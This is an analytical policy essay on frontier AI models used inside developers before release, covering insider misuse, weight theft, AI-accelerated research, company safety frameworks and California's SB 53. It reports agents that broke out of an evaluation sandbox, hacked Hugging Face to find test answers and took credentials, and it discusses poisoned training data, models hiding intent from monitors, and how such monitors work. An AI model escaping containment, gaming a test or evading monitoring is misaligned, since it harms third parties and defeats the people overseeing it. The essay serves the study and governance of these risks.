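An employee who wants to misuse a model has advantages over a customer. The employee may have access to a version that refuses nothing, and may be able to write its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any user's message. To use the model for a crime such as a cyberattack, the employee only has to get access to it, ask for help that the public version would refuse, and keep the request out of the logs or make it look like research.

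A more patient insider could tamper with training data so that later models favour that person. If those models then help to train their successors, the hidden loyalty could persist through generations of models. Apollo also describes an executive who, with a few trusted researchers, uses a secret model to gain political power. A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse or reveal the plan. A small group with enough capable AI agents would need fewer people.

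These scenarios remain hypothetical, and there appears to be no public case of an employee using an unannounced frontier model this way. Apollo's nearest real example involves a public model, xAI's Grok 3, whose system prompt at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. This shows how easily someone with access to the prompt can skew a model's answers. Far fewer people would be able to notice if the model were used only inside a company.

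Someone who gains access to a model's weights, which are files, can steal the model by copying them to outside computers. The thief can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor the stolen copy or switch it off. The thief could be an employee, possibly one working for a foreign government, or the model itself.

The danger from outside hackers is less specific to internal models. Delaney and colleagues argue that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than one that customers use through hosted access, and may be harder. But hackers may gain more from stealing it if it is much stronger than anything on sale. No theft of an unannounced frontier model's weights appears to have become public. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did take credentials and download private code, so agents can carry out parts of such a theft without being told to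 steal.

### AI models that help build their successors

Leading developers already use AI heavily to develop AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of specialists, described AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies. Anthropic later reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. It also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not always better code.

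Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

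Anthropic's experiments suggest a similar division of work. In one standard test, the model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

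The models are weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models for a better step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 per cent of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. So Claude can often improve on a researcher's mistakes but is still a poor replacement for a researcher who is on the right track.

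These abilities do not show how much faster the whole company works. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff about Mythos Preview, which was still unannounced. Their median estimate was that the model let them produce four times as much as they would without AI. The company expected the true figure to be lower. METR (2026) criticised a similar survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and its framing, and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

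The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The speed-up estimate is loose, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

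A doubling would imply a much larger effect on the researchers themselves, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out. Models improve through better methods as well as more training computation, so if the computation grows at its old rate, the methods must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, then

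research output ∝ √(labour × experiment computing)

If computing for experiments stays the same, labour must become four to nine times (2² to 3²) more productive to raise output two- to threefold. Cotra raises this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find. But if the true acceleration is only 1.4 times, similar assumptions give about three times before that adjustment, so the tenfold figure depends heavily on an uncertain measurement.

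As AI does more of the work of developing new models, its errors can reach the next model in more ways. A model may write training code, generate training data and grade the results. If it makes a subtle mistake that reviewers miss, the mistake becomes part of its successor's training. Because the successor is more capable, staff trust it with more of the work on the model after that.

Anthropic reported that human code review had become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude review proposed changes too. It estimated that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That is a real improvement, since human reviewers had missed those bugs, but the other two-thirds would still have got through. When Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, it may also miss the same mistakes it missed while writing.

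Delaney and colleagues describe at least two separate incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own written reasoning. The errors affected Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Penalising that reasoning can teach a model to hide bad intentions from monitors. Anthropic was unsure how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. Nothing suggests that an AI model caused the errors, so they do not demonstrate the whole chain.

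Anthropic also says that today's rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors. Nobody has publicly shown this happening across successive frontier models.

### A widening gap in knowledge

Research that speeds up inside a company can leave everyone else preparing for the wrong model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* illustrates this with algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little computation a developer needs to reach a given performance. Apollo assumes that efficiency normally triples each year, and imagines an internal model that raises this to ninefold. The time t, in years, that the company now needs for a normal year's progress is given by

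9ᵗ = 3, so t = ½

At double the pace, a year's progress would take six months. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is also a doubling, although METR measured performance on well-defined tasks and not efficiency alone.

In Apollo's scenario, each new model keeps speeding up work on the next. Because the gains come from better software, the company doesn't need to build new data centres, which would alert outsiders. Governments would continue planning around the public models, while a few people in one company gained abilities that only states once had, in areas such as cyberattack.

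Researchers disagree about how far this acceleration could go. Cotra argues that simply extrapolating it leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Anthropic thinks AI could eventually build its own successors, but also points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did 80 per cent of the work instantly, the process would still be only five times as fast, because the other 20 per cent would take as long as before. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is a reason to take the faster scenarios seriously, but it does not establish them.

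A smaller gap in knowledge already exists. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Anthropic's public and private accounts also differed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had made research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. The accounts are compatible, but only readers of the private one could tell how close the estimate was to two.

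### The case for internal use

Internal use has safety advantages. An internal model has thousands of users at most, while a popular product has millions, including criminals and people in distress. The developer knows who the users are and can cut off their access. If it finds a serious fault, it can shut the model down without disrupting customers.

Companies also discover dangers by using models internally. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the general public because of what it had learned about the model's hacking ability. It gave some organisations access instead, and they used the model to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. OpenAI argues that automated research could help solve alignment (making models do what people intend) and build defences against dangerous agents. A rule that made internal use very difficult could delay that work or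 push companies to release models they understand less well.

The company also has a strong interest in protecting its code and weights, since it would be the first victim of sabotage or theft. It has less incentive to prevent harm that falls on others. Even Delaney and colleagues ask developers only to argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems and other tools already available to the public, not to prove that it carries no risk.

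These advantages are strongest for a model that few people use, in a closed system, for a short time. They weaken as agents gain access to more of the company's computers. Hugging Face had never used OpenAI's prototype, and OpenAI at first missed a related version when it shut the prototype down. The argument about finding dangers also supports testing a model more than it supports using it every day. A company can test how well a model hacks without letting it rewrite the code that will train its successor.

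## What have AI companies promised about their internal models?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Their firmest promises concern models about to reach customers. Four of the five also have some rule for internal use, but only for some uses or some risks. None promises to announce a model when its staff start using it. Laws in California and the EU now call for such frameworks, though the companies still write and can change them.

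### The five frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the company's own approach, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how it meets its legal duties. The other companies have one document each, all from 2026: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (in force since 8 July), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (7 April), and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (30 June).

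In the table, "AI research" means the danger that a model greatly speeds up or automates AI development, and "CBRN" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | Does internal deployment trigger a test? | Before or after staff get access? | Which risks count for internal use? | Who decides? | Who outside is told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "In some cases" | No fixed time; the most dangerous models need safeguards "during development" | Mainly models getting around oversight | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Authorities, where the law requires an incident report; the public at launch |
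| Anthropic | A written analysis, if risks "significantly exceed" those already analysed | After: within 30 days of that finding | Misalignment in high-stakes settings; AI research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The public, with redactions; sometimes an outside reviewer |
| Google DeepMind | A review, for "high-risk internal deployments" of models at set capability levels | Before | Misalignment; AI research | "The appropriate governance function" | Governments, which it will "aim to" inform of serious unmitigated risks |
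| Meta | Yes, though not every rule applies to internal use | Before | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack; loss of control | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Authorities, "as appropriate" |
| xAI | No separate rule | Tests come before "wider deployment" | No separate list; in general CBRN, cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control | Nobody named | Authorities, where the law requires an incident report |

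As written, Meta's promise is the broadest. Meta counts making a model available only to its own staff as deployment, and it promises to assess the remaining risk before deployment. But it says some requirements apply only to certain kinds of deployment, and it promises detailed public reports only for models it releases. A Meta model therefore seems to need approval before staff use it, but outsiders can't tell which tests the approval depends on.

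Google DeepMind is clearer about which uses count. It defines a high-risk internal deployment as one that could enable a severe threat, such as using a model to build the company's security infrastructure or automate AI research. In the post announcing the previous version, the company referred to "large-scale" internal deployments (Google DeepMind, 2025). The newer wording is better because a few engineers who let a model rewrite security software may create more risk than thousands of people who use it to summarise documents.

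However, the review applies only once a model has reached one of the listed capability levels, and the full assessment that would show whether it has is due before the first *external* deployment. Google DeepMind also checks versions of a model during development, but only "as appropriate". If it skipped those checks, it might not know that a model already in use internally needed a review.

Anthropic's current policy requires it to provide explanations but doesn't require a fixed test before internal use. The 24-hour review it held before giving staff access to Mythos Preview went further than the policy requires. xAI promises to proceed with developing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable, which could in principle cover internal use. The only schedule it gives is for a full risk assessment at least once a year.

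OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A model with High capabilities needs safeguards before deployment, while one with Critical capabilities needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. This is the strongest rule in any of the frameworks for a model that will never be sold, but it covers only Critical capabilities. An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment during internal deployment but objected that it did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

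### How the promises fit the July intrusion

Several frameworks treat cyberattacks mainly as a risk from customers or from thieves who steal a model. Google DeepMind requires measures against cyber misuse only for external deployment, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with rogue staff. It would still have to secure the weights of a model that was very capable at hacking. Anthropic's policy has capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research, but none for hacking. Neither framework requires extra cyber safeguards before staff use a very capable hacking model.

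This makes sense if the only worry is an employee with bad intentions. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find answers to a test, without anyone at the company asking them to, so a rule about misalignment would have been more relevant than one about misuse. Google DeepMind has such a rule. Once a model is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that the company cannot rule out its undermining human control, the company periodically reassesses the danger, including from high-risk internal use.

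Testing is a bigger gap. The OpenAI prototype did its damage during an evaluation, before most of these rules would have applied. Google DeepMind defines internal deployment as a release to employees for internal use, which doesn't obviously include a model attacking a simulated target in a sandbox. Meta's framework covers models that the company is "developing for deployment", which might leave out a research prototype. Its highest risk level does apply to continued development, but only if that could contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Most companies use sandbox tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, but have written few rules about the danger of the tests themselves.

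A written safeguard can also fail. OpenAI's May 2026 framework lists "restricted egress by default", meaning models cannot freely send traffic out of their sandboxes. By 26 May, OpenAI's agents had used the package manager to get around that restriction, which readers of the framework could not have known.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed OpenAI, xAI, the Chinese company Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It asked, among other things, whether outside safety tests had come before or after broad internal deployment. One company said it had finished the tests before, another said it had finished them after, and a third said it had done only the tests for situational awareness, scheming and cyberattack before. Answers to an earlier round, published in the institute's *Indicator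 Survey Responses* (2025), also included a "partial" and an "after".

The companies had different requirements for internal deployments. One had no formal risk management for them, while another said it put the same effort into internal and external deployments. OpenAI pointed to its rule for Critical models, but said it had no such model and expected to update its framework before it had one.

The survey also listed safeguards that a company might require for broad internal use. Some companies restricted access to versions without refusals, and one kept records of all internal use for at least 30 days. No company ticked the options for live monitoring or for analysing all internal use for abnormal activity. One company explained that its safeguards depended on the product and the type of harm, so a blank box doesn't prove that a company did no monitoring. But the answers suggest that close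 monitoring was not yet a general requirement about half a year before OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for a week.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment "before broad internal use rather than after". It also asked the company to stop letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews the evidence and can only advise leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

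These are the companies' own answers to a questionnaire, and the institute openly campaigns for stricter rules. The admissions are still informative because a company gains nothing by falsely saying it tested a model too late.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic is the only one of the five companies that promises to publish an analysis of a model it uses only internally. The practice began with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether models deployed as of summer 2025 might act on goals of their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The report rated the risk very low but not negligible. METR reviewed that report and a later one on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the later report and sent a revised version about three weeks afterward (METR, 2026). METR expected the public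 text to change to match the revision.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers the evidence about what the models can do and tend to do, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. The report must cover every publicly available model, but it must cover an internal model only if Anthropic decides that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model that does large-scale research with full autonomy automatically meets this threshold.

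If a significantly riskier model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of it. The 30 days start when the company itself decides that the model is significantly riskier, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision. A series of models, each judged only slightly riskier than the last, could stay out of public view.

Anthropic published a 186-page report under this arrangement on 14 August 2026. It described the company's position as of 15 July, the earliest date the policy allowed it to use. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in the report and judged it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The company also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support "very low".

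Anthropic also disclosed lapses. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses several of them. In one, agents without the usual restrictions had access to sensitive resources and nobody was monitoring them. In another, a production training run directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic disclosed most of this detail without being forced to by a law or a leak. Publishing only a reassuring summary would have made the company look better, but outsiders would have learned much less.

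### METR's review of October 2026

METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and only secondarily on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

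The agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. In Delaney and colleagues' terms, it depends on the models' lack of means, so Anthropic needs better evidence about motive and opportunity before the models improve much further. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

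The review was also slow. It came 67 days after the report and 97 days after the date the report described, whereas a model can go from first internal use to announcement in six weeks.

Anthropic does not always have to arrange such a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, can request one, which may be public or private. Otherwise, the policy requires one only when a report is significantly redacted *and* covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace, probably because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, then

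normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

doubled pace: 9² = 81

so "effective" computing would have to grow 81-fold in a year. METR's separate, loose estimate of a doubling at Anthropic suggests that the company is near this threshold. Until it crosses the threshold, and unless the trust asks for a review, the public depends on Anthropic choosing to commission one.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the danger of agents running out of control inside their companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated whether each company had withheld anything important to METR's conclusions, which readers can't learn from a framework. Participation was voluntary, and xAI was not among the four.

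### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI went beyond its written framework after the intrusion. On 18 August 2026, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It said it had also tightened the isolation of its sandboxes so that an agent that broke through one barrier would not automatically reach the internet.

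OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and major training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. In the new system, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

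OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools that involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whether or not it plans to release them. The rule would therefore have covered the July prototype. It is the most useful of the new measures for unannounced models because it applies at the stage where the problems occurred.

OpenAI also probably missed its own expected deadline for updating its framework. It had told the Future of Life Institute that it expected to make the update before any model reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and eleven days later it was still saying that it would revise the framework. OpenAI had by then imposed strict controls on Astra, so the delay may have done little harm.

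OpenAI has also set itself targets of six and twelve business days for disclosing incidents, and has published six incidents. It had the Medicare intrusion on record by 12 August. Even the twelve-day target would have called for disclosure by 28 August, thirteen days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But the targets are voluntary, and OpenAI decides what counts as an incident. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and it can help with unannounced models only to the extent that its commitments begin before release.

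### Promises that a company can rewrite

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if its models were about to reach a more dangerous level and it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

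Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful company stops while others carry on, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. This argument is serious and may well be correct, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the promise, and can make it for as long as it has competitors. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

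Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to pause. It says it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions hold.

Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. People disagree about how firm those promises were. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees insisting that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it, but added that Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote Anthropic's pilot risk report, had always been more careful in conversation.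 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 did leave some room, since it allowed the company to use interim measures when it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately.

Anthropic rewrote its policy just as the old rules were about to matter. This timing adds to the suspicion that the company was trying to avoid those rules, but does not prove it. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research. Crossing it would have triggered further duties under the old policy. Anthropic (2026) records both the statement and the rewrite in its log of changes. The new policy took effect on the same day that Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to widespread internal use.

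But the same rewrite also created the regular risk reports, one of which revealed Model 2. The new policy is arguably better than the old one for finding out what a company is running internally, but it is worse as a guarantee that the company would stop.

Those who prefer frameworks to law argue that a company can correct a framework in weeks. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. One fixed an ambiguity readers had found in the definition of a doubling, and another let the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve outside reviewers. OpenAI issued new monitoring rules within a month of the intrusion. GovAI also points out that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on the companies' frameworks, so voluntary rules can serve as a trial for compulsory ones.

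Companies can loosen rules just as quickly. In April 2026, Meta changed its framework's instruction for a model at the critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The same revision tightened the rules in one respect, by making it easier for a model to count as critical, but it removed the only instruction that would have halted a project. Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and responded by extending the interval to six months. It explained that rushing makes tests worse, which is reasonable. A regulator might have agreed, but Anthropic would have needed its permission to change the deadline.

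No outsider has to agree to these changes. Anthropic's board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. OpenAI presents important changes to a board committee and gives itself 30 days to publish them afterwards. At Meta, the two executives who approve models for deployment also confirm changes to the framework. Being able to change the rules quickly helps when a company discovers a new danger, as OpenAI did in July. But it also lets a company rewrite a promise to stop when stopping would be expensive, which is when the promise is meant to apply.

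## What must developers tell US authorities about unreleased models?

No US law appears to require a developer to tell an authority that a particular unreleased model exists. California comes closest, because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, and to report certain serious incidents even if the model never goes on sale. But three of its four incident categories involve deaths, injuries or more than a billion dollars of damage, so the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face fits at most one of them. New York and Illinois will have similar laws from the start of 2027, and some bills in Congress would go further.

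### Why most duties begin at release

Release is a convenient time for regulators to step in because it has a date, the product has mostly stopped changing, and customers will complain if something is wrong. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Kwon and Casper, compares US and EU rules as of January 2026 and traces the weaknesses in frontier AI law to assumptions from product regulation. Legislators assumed that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it, that the danger comes from outside use, and that duties should therefore start when the product reaches the market. These assumptions fail for a model that writes its developer's code while the developer is still training it. The paper finds three resulting gaps, in the laws' scope, the timing of assessments, and what regulators can find out.

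The gap in scope comes largely from definitions. In the California and New York laws, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so giving it to thousands of employees does not count. Both laws have separate provisions on internal use. For example, a large developer must explain how it reviews a model's risks when deciding whether to use it "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". Anthropic's staff used Model 2 "heavily", which presumably counts as extensive use. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the July prototype, so OpenAI could reasonably have decided that this provision did not apply.

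Assessments also go out of date. Developers have a reason to keep a released model stable because customers build software around a particular version, but they can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily through February while connecting it to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, but the company would not have had to disclose anything if it judged each change too small to matter. A quarterly summary might include the difference, up to three months late.

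The information gap is the hardest to close. A regulator can usually demand documents only from a company it knows the law covers. For an internal model, the facts that would show whether the law covers the company, such as the model's training computation and what staff use it for, are in the company's own records.

According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill would ban anyone from deploying such a system without complying, and the department could request code, training data and weights. But the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model that the developer keeps in its custody. Kwon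 and Casper point out that a company could run such a model for years in breach of its duty to take part, and that only a whistleblower or a later release would reveal it.

Later events support them. The public learned about OpenAI's prototype because the prototype broke into another company, and about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

### California's SB 53

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to any "frontier developer". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. The law can therefore apply before a model is finished. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model pretrained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would cross the threshold if post-training used more than 10²⁵.

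Most of the duties and all of the fines apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more. But a company that raised billions from investors, trained a very strong model and sold nothing would not count as large. It would still have to report a critical safety incident, but California could not fine it under this law for failing to. This is odd, because the public is least likely to hear about models from a company with no products.

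A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside testers. A developer doesn't have to publish a report for a model that it keeps inside the company or shares with outsiders mainly for development or evaluation, so sending a model to a testing company such as Irregular doesn't count as deployment. It is less clear whether giving customers early access does, as with those who tried Claude Mythos in March 2026, because they may be both evaluating the model and using it for work.

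Some duties under SB 53 apply to unreleased models. A large developer must publish and follow a frontier safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights and catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law thus makes companies' voluntary promises enforceable, but lets the companies choose most of those promises.

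A large developer that assesses the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally must send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. This is the closest US law comes to requiring routine notice of internal models, but the requirement is weak because the developer doesn't have to list its models or attach test results. It could write about "our internal systems" without revealing that one of them was much stronger than any model on sale. Kwon and Casper note that the state has no independent technical means of checking what it receives.

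The developer must report an incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report to the office includes the date, a short description, why the event qualifies as an incident, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also submit reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one itself.

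California keeps incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential. Both are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials who need to know may read the summaries. The office can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. A report might describe an unpatched flaw, which is a good reason for secrecy, but the exemption does not end when the flaw is fixed.

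A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to collect. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A fine for one missed report is therefore unlikely to worry a leading developer much, though a public lawsuit might.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has nearly the same provisions on internal use. It too requires confidential quarterly summaries and leaves "extensively" undefined. The main difference is that a developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. The law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

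RAISE also requires registration, which California does not. Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, it must file a statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and it must renew the statement every two years. This partly solves the problem of a regulator not knowing whom to ask. But the register identifies only companies, so OpenAI's entry would not list the July prototype.

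Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline. If these laws had been in force in July 2026, the shorter deadline would have helped only if the intrusion counted as a reportable incident.

### The July intrusion under SB 53

SB 53 doesn't exempt unreleased models from incident reporting. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, and testing is part of development. OpenAI's prototype was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, so its training probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, the law's threshold for a frontier model, although size alone doesn't determine training compute. Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion depends mainly on whether it was one of the four kinds of event that the law calls critical safety incidents.

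One incident that developers must report is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury". The agents took credentials and private code from Hugging Face, but no public evidence suggests that they took a frontier model's weights or that anyone was hurt, so this clause plainly does not apply. It also would not apply if a spy copied the weights of OpenAI's strongest secret model, until somebody was injured as a result. The same law's definition for whistleblowers is wider and includes damage to property, so an employee could be legally protected for reporting a theft that the company had no duty to report.

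Harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" also counts. The law defines such a risk partly by conduct and partly by scale. The July incident fits the listed conduct well, since it includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. But it does not fit the scale, because the risk must be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A lawyer might argue that the clause requires only some harm from a risk of that size, and that the July incident was a small instance of a much larger danger. That reading is strained, because a stolen password is hardly the materialization of a risk of mass casualties.

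Loss of control better describes what happened, but SB 53 counts it only if it causes death or bodily injury, so this clause does not cover the incident either.

The remaining clause requires no harm. It applies if a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour within an evaluation designed to elicit it. Each part is open to argument:

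- The sandbox was a control, and the agents subverted it. But they did so mainly by exploiting software flaws, which is closer to burglary than to lying. Using someone else's credentials is arguably deceptive, though at Hugging Face the deceived party was not the developer. The case is stronger for the agents' administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, if they got it by posing as someone with authority.
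- The exclusion probably does not apply. OpenAI designed the test to see whether models could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. The company could reply that it had asked the agents to hack and had turned down their refusals, so it should have expected something like this.
- The agents showed that they could attack a real company without human direction, using previously unknown flaws. That is good evidence of increased risk. On the other side, they were looking for test answers and took a limited amount of data, and the law sets no measure of what is "material".

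OpenAI could therefore have defended either reporting or not reporting. Deception is the weakest point in the case for reporting, since it has little to do with why the intrusion was dangerous. An agent that broke out openly and did the same damage would be just as dangerous.

California might have a better case under the duty to follow a published framework. In May 2026, OpenAI staff let training runs continue after seeing agents get around the outbound traffic restriction listed in the company's framework. OpenAI did have the restriction in place, and a safeguard's failure doesn't necessarily violate the framework. But the Attorney General could argue that a company is no longer complying if it carries on knowing that its safeguard isn't working.

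The state will not say whether OpenAI filed a report, because such filings are confidential. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised totals. Few companies are large enough for the law to cover, so even a total could be revealing. A total of zero would show that the state had reviewed no report of the July intrusion. A penalty would be easier to notice, because the Attorney General has to seek it in court.

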